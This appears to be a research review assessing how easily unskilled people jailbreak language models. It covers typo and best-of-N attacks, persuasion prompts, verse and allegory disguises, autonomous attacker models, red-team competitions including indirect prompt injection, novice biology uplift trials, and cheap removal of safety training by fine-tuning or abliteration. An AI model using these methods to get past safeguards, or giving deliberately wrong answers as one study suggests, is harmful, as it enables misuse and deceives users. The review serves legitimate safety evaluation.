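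GPT-4o, a closed model, complied with 34.9% of the requests in their original form when tested in November 2024. Deleting characters added 9.3 percentage points, and no other change added more than 5.3. The starting rate is high partly because SORRY-Bench covers a broad range of requests, including one for a fundraising email that stirs up prejudice against a political party. Developers don't all agree on which of these requests a model should refuse.

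The headline gains compare 25 attempts containing random errors with one attempt at the original request. The researchers ran the models at their least random setting, where the original request always gets the same answer, so the gains combine the effect of the errors with the effect of 24 extra attempts. When they let the models vary their answers and sent the original request 25 times, the success rate rose, and adding random errors tended to lower it again. Deletion was the only type of error that still helped, and only against Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. Someone using a chat window, where answers normally vary, might therefore do about as well by repeating the original request.

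Larger models tended to be safer, but not reliably. Phi 3 Medium was easier to attack than the smaller Phi 3 Mini. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it can run on cheaper hardware, also affected safety. At 8 bits per weight, attack success rates changed by no more than 5 points. At 4 bits, most of the models became easier to attack, and the average success rate against Llama 3 rose by 10.5 points. People with ordinary computers often run quantised models, so a test of the full-precision version may understate how easily they can get harmful answers. Qwen 2 7B seemed to become safer at 4 bits, but this may only be because its answers had become worse.

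Extra training against attacks had the largest effect. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful answers, cut the average attack success rate on Mistral 7B by 55.9 points. However, that model had no explicit safety training, and Llama 3 gained much less. Another method, adversarial training, trains the model on examples of attacks. The researchers tested a version of Zephyr that had been trained this way to resist GCG strings 20 tokens long. It also resisted random strings of that length or longer, but the protection faded as the strings got shorter, so an attacker could get around it with a shorter string. The model had also begun to refuse harmless questions with a long random string attached, apparently because it had partly learned to refuse gibberish.

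Newer models have superseded all the open models in the experiment. Meta has released Llama 4, and Alibaba and Mistral AI have released several newer generations. People can still download and run the old models, so the results remain relevant to anyone who does.

The closest thing to a replication on recent models comes from a related attack, described in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024). A script shuffled letters, changed capitals at random and altered individual characters in each request, making thousands of attempts if necessary. Success rose steadily with the number of attempts, roughly following the power law described earlier, and the attack eventually worked on most requests, even against leading closed models of the time. When He and colleagues tested the attack on three recent closed models, it succeeded on at most 12% of requests, though with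 only 20 calls per request. More calls would presumably raise success on the newer models, but someone who sends a hosted service hundreds of garbled versions of one harmful request is easy to notice.

### Ordinary persuasion

An attacker who can't write a script can still try to persuade a model to comply. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven techniques from a popular book on the psychology of influence. They asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. For each technique, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone without the persuasion. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, technique and prompt type, or 126,000 in total. A language model graded each answer as no, partial or full compliance,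 and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

Average compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion. Compliance rose for all 21 pairs of model and technique, and the increase was statistically significant for 19 of them.

| Technique | What the persuasive prompt adds | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request first | 47% | 83% |
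| Social proof | A remark that other people often ask this | 57% | 76% |
| Scarcity | A deadline | 54% | 63% |
| Unity | A family tie to the person asking | 23% | 45% |
| Authority | A famous scientist as the person asking | 25% | 35% |
| Reciprocity | A sign that the user has gone to some trouble | 24% | 31% |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% |

The control prompts omit the technique under test, yet their compliance rates range from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than the effect of any single technique. In the published example, the control for commitment is just the question itself. If that was so throughout, the bare question succeeded 47% of the time, more often than the persuasive prompts for unity, authority (inventing a famous chemist), reciprocity or liking (flattering the model).

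Commitment is the clear exception. People also use it without intending to manipulate, because it is natural to start with an easier question and work up to the harder one.

The researchers ran a pilot on many substances and chose ones for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the 35% starting rate does not measure how willing these models are to help people make drugs. This selection makes an effect easier to detect, but it leaves out requests that models always refuse, where persuasion may not work at all.

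*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preliminary study, tested GPT-4o mini and found a much larger effect, with compliance rising from 33.4% to 72.1% across 28,000 conversations. The newer models reason before they answer, and their reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was trying to flatter them. They may well be more resistant, but the earlier study also included a milder request, to insult the user, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure how much resistance has improved.

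An attacker needs no technique for some models and subjects. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models directly to argue for things like joining extremist groups. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

### Verse and other literary disguises

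In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as poems and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine developers. Press accounts have given a different number, such as the Indian Express's report that researchers had used poetic language to trick 31 systems. That number matches a later experiment in which an overlapping team used other literary styles.

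The researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, and on average the models gave unsafe answers to 62% of them. They published no result for the same 20 requests in prose, so the figure doesn't show how much the verse contributed. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) compares 20 poems with 20 prose requests on one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B. The model gave unsafe answers to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose requests, which is no real difference.

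The larger half of the experiment is better evidence. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, used one fixed set of instructions to turn 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a public benchmark, into verse. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and five people checked a sample of 600. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.1% for the prose requests to 43.1% for the poems. Qwen3-14B showed a similar rise in the 2026 experiment, from 10% to 47%.

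The effect varied widely between developers. Verse raised the rate of unsafe answers from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose. The technique is universal only in a loose sense, given these differences and its average success rate of less than half.

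Careful writing still seems to help against the more resistant models. Claude Opus 4.1 gave unsafe answers to 7 of the 20 handwritten poems (35%) and to 5.5% of the machine-written ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 9 of 20 (45%) and 9.7%. The two sets cover different subjects, so the comparison is rough. Machine-written verse was enough against DeepSeek's models.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) reports the later experiment, which tested 31 models. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote AILuminate requests in five styles, including mock theology, bureaucratic jargon and a rambling memoir. Each prompt asked the tested model to interpret the text in a way that would lead it to spell out the hidden instructions. This combines Wei and colleagues' two ideas, since the style is unfamiliar and the scholarly task competes with the refusal. The models gave unsafe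 answers to 3.8% of the original requests and about 55% of the rewritten ones. Mock theology worked best, at 65%, and the memoir worst, at 37%.

This is the closest thing to a replication of the verse result on 2026 models, and unsafe answer rates again varied widely by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of the rewritten requests, Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.6%, GPT-5.4 to 30.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 73.2% and Grok 4.20 to 77.2%. Neither Claude model gave any unsafe answers to requests about weapons of mass destruction.

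Wei and colleagues warned that larger models might be more vulnerable to disguised requests because they understand more disguises. Bisconti and colleagues saw signs of this in the GPT-5 family, where the smallest model answered none of the 20 poems, the middle one answered one and the largest answered two, but these numbers are too small to show much. With machine-written verse, the three sizes of Gemini 2.5 were within two points of one another. In the later experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the larger Claude 4.6 models, although it is also older. Random typing errors tended to work better on smaller models. On this evidence, a model's developer is a much better predictor of its vulnerability than its size.

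### Skill for hire

A language model did nearly all the writing in both large literary experiments. Someone had to devise the instructions first, but anyone who obtained them could produce hundreds of disguised requests without literary talent, paying for the model's use by the token.

Cheap assistants can also run the whole attack. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave several reasoning models general instructions to jailbreak another model, then left them to plan and carry on the conversation with no further human help. Nearly every harmful request in the test got past the refusals in at least one pairing of attacker and target, though some targets resisted far better than others. The person behind such an attack needs to supply only the goal and the fee, which may be small. According to The Indian Express, researchers from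 Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 in 2025 getting six models to produce a variety of harmful answers.

A rented attacker model's success probably depends on how capable it is relative to its target. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) by having many models attack many others in conversation, measuring each model's capability by its score on a general benchmark. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The capability gap therefore predicted success better than either model's capability alone would.

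An attacker who keeps using the same cheap assistant will do worse against hosted models as developers replace them. But cheap assistants improve too, so the attacker may only need to switch to a newer one. The attacker also needs an assistant that will help with an attack, which may rule out the most capable ones. A downloaded model never improves, so each better assistant makes it easier to attack. An open-weight model that resisted cheap attacks at its release may not resist them two years later.

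However, a known recipe can make up for a lack of capability. The scaling law applies to attackers that have to devise their own prompts. The small open-weight model that He and colleagues used only reworded requests with known tricks, yet it succeeded on most requests to GPT-5, a far more capable model. The literary results don't fit a simple law of capability gaps either. The same rewritten requests from DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded about eight times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro as against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both targets were recent models from leading developers, so a difference in safety training is a more likely explanation than a difference in capability. For someone with a cheap assistant, the choice of target and a good recipe may matter more than the quality of the assistant.

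### Successes that may be worthless

Critics of these experiments object that many of the recorded successes may be useless to an attacker, because the judge may misclassify a harmless answer as harmful, or the model may comply but give a low-quality answer.

Vega and colleagues measured the first kind of error. Three of them read 1,220 sets of answers, one person to each set, and compared their verdicts with the judge's. At first they counted a request as successful if the judge flagged any of the 25 answers. For requests with randomly replaced characters, the judge then reported a success in 19.7% of the sets in which the human reader had found none, compared with 2.4% for unaltered requests. Errors of that size could have produced much of the measured gain. The researchers therefore required at least three flagged answers for requests with randomly replaced characters, which cut the false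 successes to 4.9% but missed 10.2% of the real ones. The gains of 11 to 21 points were calculated after this correction.

The literary experiments are more exposed to this criticism. Galisai and colleagues told their three judges to mark an answer as unsafe whenever they were uncertain, and showed them the answer without the request. A judge is more likely to be uncertain about an essay interpreting an allegory than about a flat refusal, so the instruction probably inflated the 55% more than the 3.8%. All three judges were also among the 31 models tested. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to over-report unsafe answers, but think their own rates are probably a lower bound because they judged conservatively. That is hard to reconcile with their criteria, which counted an answer as unsafe if it engaged compliantly with a harmful request.

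Judge error can't explain everything, though. The same judges found few unsafe answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to the same poems, so they weren't flagging every reply to a poem. The difference between developers is probably more reliable than any individual percentage.

The quality of the answers is harder to measure, because few researchers can or should check whether instructions for a weapon would work. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success and reported only an impression that the answers were often accurate. Meincke and colleagues counted an answer as full compliance only if it included details such as quantities or temperatures, but detailed synthesis instructions can still be wrong.

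In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues argued that many evaluations gave credit for any answer that wasn't a refusal. They built a judge that also scores how specific and convincing an answer is. By that standard, many published jailbreaks were much less effective than their inventors had claimed. Some also made the model worse at ordinary questions, which suggests that the disguise itself reduced the model's ability to answer well.

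In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, which they called the jailbreak tax. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and compared the models' accuracy with that of the originals. Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy only slightly, while others eliminated most of it. The size of the loss may not carry over to dangerous subjects such as chemistry, but the result shows that bypassed refusals don't all yield equally useful answers.

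The jailbreak tax probably varies among the attacks in this section. A request in an unusual code or an elaborate allegory gives the model extra work, and it may miss part of the question. Persuasion and repeated asking leave the question intact, so there is less reason to expect a worse answer. A degraded answer also matters more to someone like the jailbreaker described earlier, who knows no chemistry, than to the chemist, who might notice the problem.

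### What a script can stand in for

If the judge is right and the answer is useful, a crude script's success sets a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because anyone with more skill or money could use the same attack or others. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because 25 misspelled requests are a small sample of what people might type.

The lower bound applies to the systems the researchers tested, which were usually models they reached through an API or ran on their own computers. A consumer service may have additional safeguards. The Indian Express quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that bypassing one of the company's safeguards does not bypass the others, but these experiments cannot show whether that is true. Vega and colleagues suggest that a simple spelling corrector might stop random errors before they reach the model, but they did not test one. An open-weight model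 running on a user's own computer has none of these additional safeguards, so the lower bound applies to it directly.

None of these experiments used members of the public as attackers. People, unlike scripts, can get bored or worry about losing an account, and few would think of disguising a request as medieval theology unless they had read about it, so the experiments may overstate what unskilled people achieve. But they may also understate it, because both literary experiments allowed only one message per request, and a person who gets a refusal can write back.

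## Studies of people without expertise

Researchers have to observe unskilled people using a model to learn what they type and what they do after a refusal, because a script sends only what it was programmed to send.

### Novices and self-rated experts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to jailbreak GPT-3.5, then a widely used model. The participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers called the 46 who chose 5 or lower "novices" and the other 46 "experts". These labels exaggerate the difference, since all the novices had used ChatGPT before and few of the experts rated themselves 8 or above.

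Everyone tried to get as detailed an answer as possible to the same request, which asked for help with a believable fake news story. They could try as often as they liked, starting a new conversation each time. Half of each group could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Each participant received a $15 gift card.

Safety training withstood the novices' first attempts. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by typing in the request unchanged, compared with 11 of the experts, and this never worked. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these also failed.

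Many novices then began disguising their requests. Some claimed that the answer would protect somebody from harm, and every participant who tried this got at least one detailed answer. The novices' disguises were more varied than those of the experts, most of whom imitated prompts already on the internet. Yu and colleagues suggest that this was because the novices knew fewer prompts to copy.

Experience still helped. Human raters scored the answers for detail, and experts reached the highest scores more often than novices did. Experts also succeeded more times in total, while some novices never succeeded. Yu and colleagues conclude that people often succeeded regardless of expertise, but this is true only in the sense that a lack of expertise didn't rule out success.

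Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference, though with 46 people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest one. Full automation was much more effective. The researchers built a system that repeatedly rewrote and retried a failed prompt, for up to 100 rounds. It succeeded with 729 of the 766 prompts that had failed for participants. The remaining 37 were mostly the short, blunt requests participants had started with.

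GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison of novices and experts on a recent model. The study also used a single, fairly mild request. Its success rates are therefore weak evidence about current models, but people may still behave as its participants did, first asking outright, then arguing with the refusal, and then, in some cases, thinking of a story.

### Public competitions

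Red-teaming competitions, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, attract far more participants than laboratory studies, but their organizers usually record less about each participant.

In 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, could attack eight language models, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. The participants weren't all hackers. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* mentions 220 community college students and others from organisations that new technology tends to reach late. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, give a total of 2,244 people and 17,469 conversations, or about eight conversations each. These figures don't show how many attacks succeeded.

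*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US government pilot in late 2024 that recruited even more openly. Any US resident could join, and 457 people enrolled to look for failures in three models. People who sign up for such an event are still more curious about AI than most.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a 2023 online competition that gave more than 2,800 people ten challenges. In each, a model was told to do an ordinary job, such as translation, and the competitor had to make it print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. Competitors solved nine within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emoji. Since the target phrase was harmless, the competition tested whether people could override a model's instructions, not whether they could get past its safety training.

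In the practice area, 7.7% of 560,161 prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of 41,596 official entries. Most of the difference must come from people entering prompts they had already seen work. A competition's attack success rate therefore depends heavily on the stage at which the organisers count attempts. The practice prompts were anonymous, so we can't tell from them how many people were behind the 43,295 successes.

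Later competitions focused on AI agents, which are models connected to tools such as email, a web browser or a company's records. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a large one in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and that more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least once in each of the 44 scenarios.

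*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Gray Swan competition, which covered only indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page so that another person's agent will read and follow them. Attacks usually also had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

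| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 (practice area) | Over 2,800 in the whole competition | 560,161 | 43,295 | 7.7% |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | About 3.4% |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection only | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

The competitions differ too much in their tasks for the last column to show a trend. The 2025 organisers also published a much higher average ASR of 12.7%, because they divided successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Direct requests in a chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect injection in 27.1%. The 5.7% figure is more relevant to a low-cost attacker who wants a harmful answer. Someone who plants instructions in an email is attacking the recipient, and the model would not protect the recipient by refusing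 their request.

### A few people with many successes

Dziemian and colleagues found that contributions to the second Gray Swan competition followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few people account for much of the total. They warn that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The 8,648 successes average about 19 per person, but hardly anyone would be near that average if, for example, a tenth of the participants had produced nine tenths of the successes. Those 46 people would have averaged about 169 each and the other 418 about two.

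A competition's attack success rate is therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary participant can do. Public competitions can also attract skilled attackers. Gray Swan's 2025 competition was open to people around the world, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls the participants "expert red-teamers".

Prizes make this worse, since they attract people who expect to win and keep them trying for weeks. They also affect which models people attack. HackAPrompt doubled the points for beating ChatGPT and offered a separate prize for beating FLAN-T5, a small open-weight model. Competitors sent 276,506 practice prompts to ChatGPT and 227,801 to FLAN-T5, but only 55,854 to GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was the default and the organisers had expected it to be the most popular. In the 2025 competition, part of the $171,800 in prizes depended on the total number of successes, so competitors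 had a reason to repeat a working attack wherever they could.

The competition also provides evidence about whether attacks can be reused. Afterwards, the organisers selected up to five strong attacks for each combination of model and scenario and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt caused violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models failed in nearly all the scenarios, including models that had not been in the competition. One attack, which a person could reuse by changing only the task description, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Only a few people are good at finding jailbreaks, but that may not hinder unskilled attackers much if one of those people publishes a working attack.

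Those models date from early 2025 or before, and Gray Swan has not published most of the attacks. Participants in the second competition also had unusual help, since they could read the agent's whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. Gray Swan has continued the competition, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so there may soon be enough data to follow the same participants over time.

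### Novices with a model and a biology problem

In biology studies, "novice" means someone without skill in biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 novices for Scale AI, a company that supplies and evaluates AI training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Some had experience testing language models, and a few were expert red-teamers. As a group, they were more like jailbreakers without scientific training than scientists new to chatbots.

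The participants worked at a computer on problems whose answers could help legitimate research or misuse, such as working out why a virology procedure had failed. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who could program, did longer tasks, and each person worked either with models or with only the internet. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and participants could switch between them.

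Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts without them, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices could take an hour and a half.

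The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models averaged 49%, while the novices using them averaged 25%. The novices were also poor judges of their own answers. Novices who used models and reported 100% confidence scored about 45% on average.

Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. In the abstract, they instead wrote that most participants "reported little difficulty". They concluded that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations.

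The evidence is weaker than either wording suggests. After each task, participants wrote a paragraph or more about how it had gone. The suggested questions covered where they had got stuck and when the model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but not safeguards or refusals. A language model then labelled the notes. Participants who didn't mention safeguards or refusals counted as having had no difficulty with them.

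The labels look unreliable. The same process recorded a model refusal for 24.7% of participants who had models and 22.1% of those in the internet-only group, who had none. A few in that group may have broken the rules and used models, but probably not that many. The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of people in a group of 57 or fewer. They do fit 69 out of 77, so some people may have been counted more than once.

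Several of the question sets were also close to an ordinary biology exam, so participants may not have had to get past a safeguard to answer them. A model has little reason to refuse to discuss why cells died in a dish. On the longest virology task, however, two of the four models that the researchers tested without participants refused most or all of the prompts. A participant who got a refusal could switch to another model in the same window. The study is fairly good evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 did little to slow these people down on these questions, but much weaker evidence about the information that developers try hardest to withhold.

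Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. That could well be true, given how confident the novices were in their mistakes. But wrong answers would also mislead honest students who asked the same question, and developers can't easily distinguish them from people who intend misuse.

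### From an answer to a finished task

A model can write a complete fake news story, but it can only give instructions to someone who wants to make a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can help a novice get beyond having instructions.

One study recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. After four hours of training in using language models, 77 of them, chosen at random, could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone then worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no human guidance beyond safety training. The main outcome was completing a sequence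 of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

That does not establish that the models were useless, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing how low the rates were, they therefore designed an analysis that combined the results of all five tasks in the study, including two outside the main sequence. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would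 mean no effect, but a tripling is unlikely.

Other results also point to a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 tracked steps, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The models were less helpful with assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

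The models ran without safety classifiers, which are a large part of the usual protection. The models may still have had their ordinary safety training, so participants might have met some refusals. The trial therefore gives some idea of what novices can do with most safeguards removed. In this lab in mid-2025, they could not do much more with the models than with a search engine.

On computer-based tasks, models of the same generation had more than tripled novices' accuracy. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the intuition described earlier that written help leaves most of the physical work undone. Hong and colleagues also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But their participants couldn't study at home, ask a friend or continue after eight weeks, all of which a real attacker might do. Models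 have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so a repetition might not give the same result.

Refusals can prevent harm even on tasks that most people would fail anyway. Suppose that 1,000 people want to do something harmful and that 5% of those who try will succeed. If safeguards stop half of them from trying, 25 people succeed instead of 50. This assumes that the people whom safeguards stop are as likely to succeed as anyone else. But someone who gives up after two refusals would probably also give up after two failed cell cultures, so stopping half of the people would probably prevent fewer than half of the successes.

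### Volunteers and permitted tasks

Participants in these studies didn't have to fear the police or, for the study tasks, losing their accounts, which should make them bolder than real offenders. But they also had no strong personal reason to want a fake news story or a virus sample. Yu and colleagues' participants could leave whenever they were bored and received a gift card after the session, whereas someone with a grudge might keep trying for months. Logs recovered from low-skilled offenders are better evidence about motivation, but they lack a control group.

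Ethics rules allow researchers to ask volunteers for a fake story, a meaningless phrase or a harmless virus, but not to ask them to assemble a weapon. These studies therefore mostly omit the requests that models are trained hardest to refuse, and their success rates probably overstate how often unskilled people would succeed with them.

Even so, studies with people can show things that automated tests can't. An experimenter who programs an attack assumes the attacker knows it, whereas most of Yu and colleagues' novices started with no technique. An automated judge can rate an answer as detailed and harmful, but only a test with people at a lab bench can show whether a beginner can use it. People also adapt in ways that are hard to program. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and argues that humans tend to outperform automated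 attacks, especially when the defences change or the system is complicated. That claim is about motivated competitors and may not hold for first-time attackers.

None of these studies gave comparable groups of novices the same model with and without its safeguards, which would test safety training more directly. Hong and colleagues varied access to models, with the classifiers off throughout, and Zhang and colleagues compared access to models with access to the internet. Measuring the effect on finished laboratory work would be expensive. If safeguards cut the completion rate from 5% to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Counting how many people obtain a correct and usable answer would require far fewer participants, and would at least show how much difference the refusals made.

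## What it costs to remove safety training from a model

An attacker who downloads a model can alter its weights once to make it comply with nearly every later request, however bluntly worded, instead of having to get past its refusals one request at a time. This spreads the cost of the alteration over all of those requests. If the alteration costs $2.50 and the model then answers 1,000 harmful questions, it adds a quarter of a cent to the cost of each answer.

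### Ways to remove refusals

The most familiar method is fine-tuning on harmful examples. The attacker collects harmful requests with compliant answers and trains the model to imitate those answers. Usually the attacker trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, instead of the whole model.

Preference-based retraining needs no example answers. It uses the same kind of reinforcement learning as safety training, in which another model scores the answers, but the attacker sets the scoring to reward compliance instead of refusal.

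Abliteration edits a model's weights without training. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in 13 chat models depended largely on a single "direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppressing that pattern stops most refusals and leaves most other behaviour intact. The method requires a few hundred prompts and one graphics processor (GPU).

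### The cost record

Removing refusals was already cheap in October 2023. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that uploading ten harmful examples to OpenAI's own fine-tuning service removed them from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. In the same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that fine-tuning also removed refusals from a leading open-weight model from Meta. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) did the same for Meta's next generation of models. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai et al., 2026), from Microsoft, removed refusals from 15 open-weight models through preference-based retraining on a single prompt.

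| Model and date | Training material | Hardware and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, October 2023 | 10 harmful examples | OpenAI's fine-tuning service | Under $0.20 |
| Llama 2-Chat, up to 70 billion parameters, October 2023 | Machine-written harmful requests and answers | One GPU | Under $200, including the examples |
| Llama 3 8B, July 2024 | Sets of about 5,000 and 18,000 examples | One GPU, 5 minutes | Under $0.50 |
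| Llama 3 70B, July 2024 | The same | One GPU, 45 minutes | Under $2.50 |
| 15 models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, February 2026 | One prompt, with no example answer | Not reported | Not reported |

The drop from $200 to $2.50 for a 70-billion-parameter model overstates the progress. The $200 includes the cost of producing training examples, while Volkov reused examples from earlier work and counted only the GPU rental. Still, he removed the smaller model's safety training in 30 minutes on a free online service. With newer methods, he cut the time on a single GPU to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. He expected costs to fall another two- to tenfold in 2025, though they are already so low that a further drop would make little difference.

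The original Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 744 of 783 harmful requests written for Lermen and colleagues' study, while the altered version refused five.

Qi and colleagues showed that a hosted model is also vulnerable if the company lets customers fine-tune it. Inspecting the uploaded examples may not be enough to prevent this. In one test, training on ten examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful, but taught the model to put obedience first, made it comply with almost any request. Even harmless training data weakened refusals somewhat. The company can still restrict its fine-tuning service or check the resulting model.

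Microsoft trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a single prompt that asked for an alarming fake news story and didn't mention violence or crime. The model then complied with 93% of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 13%. Compliance also rose on subjects far from fake news, which suggests that the training suppressed a general tendency to refuse.

The attack needs only one prompt as training data, but it takes more effort than that suggests. Russinovich and colleagues adjusted the training settings for each model family, paid to use a capable hosted model to score the answers, and did not publish their code. A person with little LLM skill would probably find abliteration easier, since software now automates it. In its summary of the work, Microsoft (2026) said it was not arguing that current safety training is ineffective, because such training reduces harmful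 output in many real deployments, which is true when users do not modify the weights.

### What an altered model can still do

The early studies found almost no loss of general ability. Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 62% on a broad test of knowledge before its safety training was removed and 63% after. Volkov also found very little loss. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, which may miss damage to longer answers.

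Microsoft's tests of 15 models included mathematics problems and detailed instructions. After training on one prompt, ten of the models lost at least 10 percentage points on at least one of these two tests. Qwen3-14B's score in mathematics fell from 92% to 71%, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters fell from 59% to 25% at following instructions. When Russinovich and colleagues trained on a larger set of prompts, the same scores were 91% and 55%, so for these two models using a single prompt saved data but reduced ability more. None of the 15 models lost more than 3 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

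A model that no longer refuses may also be less helpful to an attacker than its compliance rate suggests. The altered GPT-OSS-20B complied with more than 90% of requests on four of the five safety tests, but scored only 46% on StrongREJECT, which also measures answer quality. Another study, which Young cites, found that removing the refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but the score on security tasks only from 46% to 50%. Removing refusals gives the attacker access to what the model could already do, which may not be much for a small model.

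### The price of a copy

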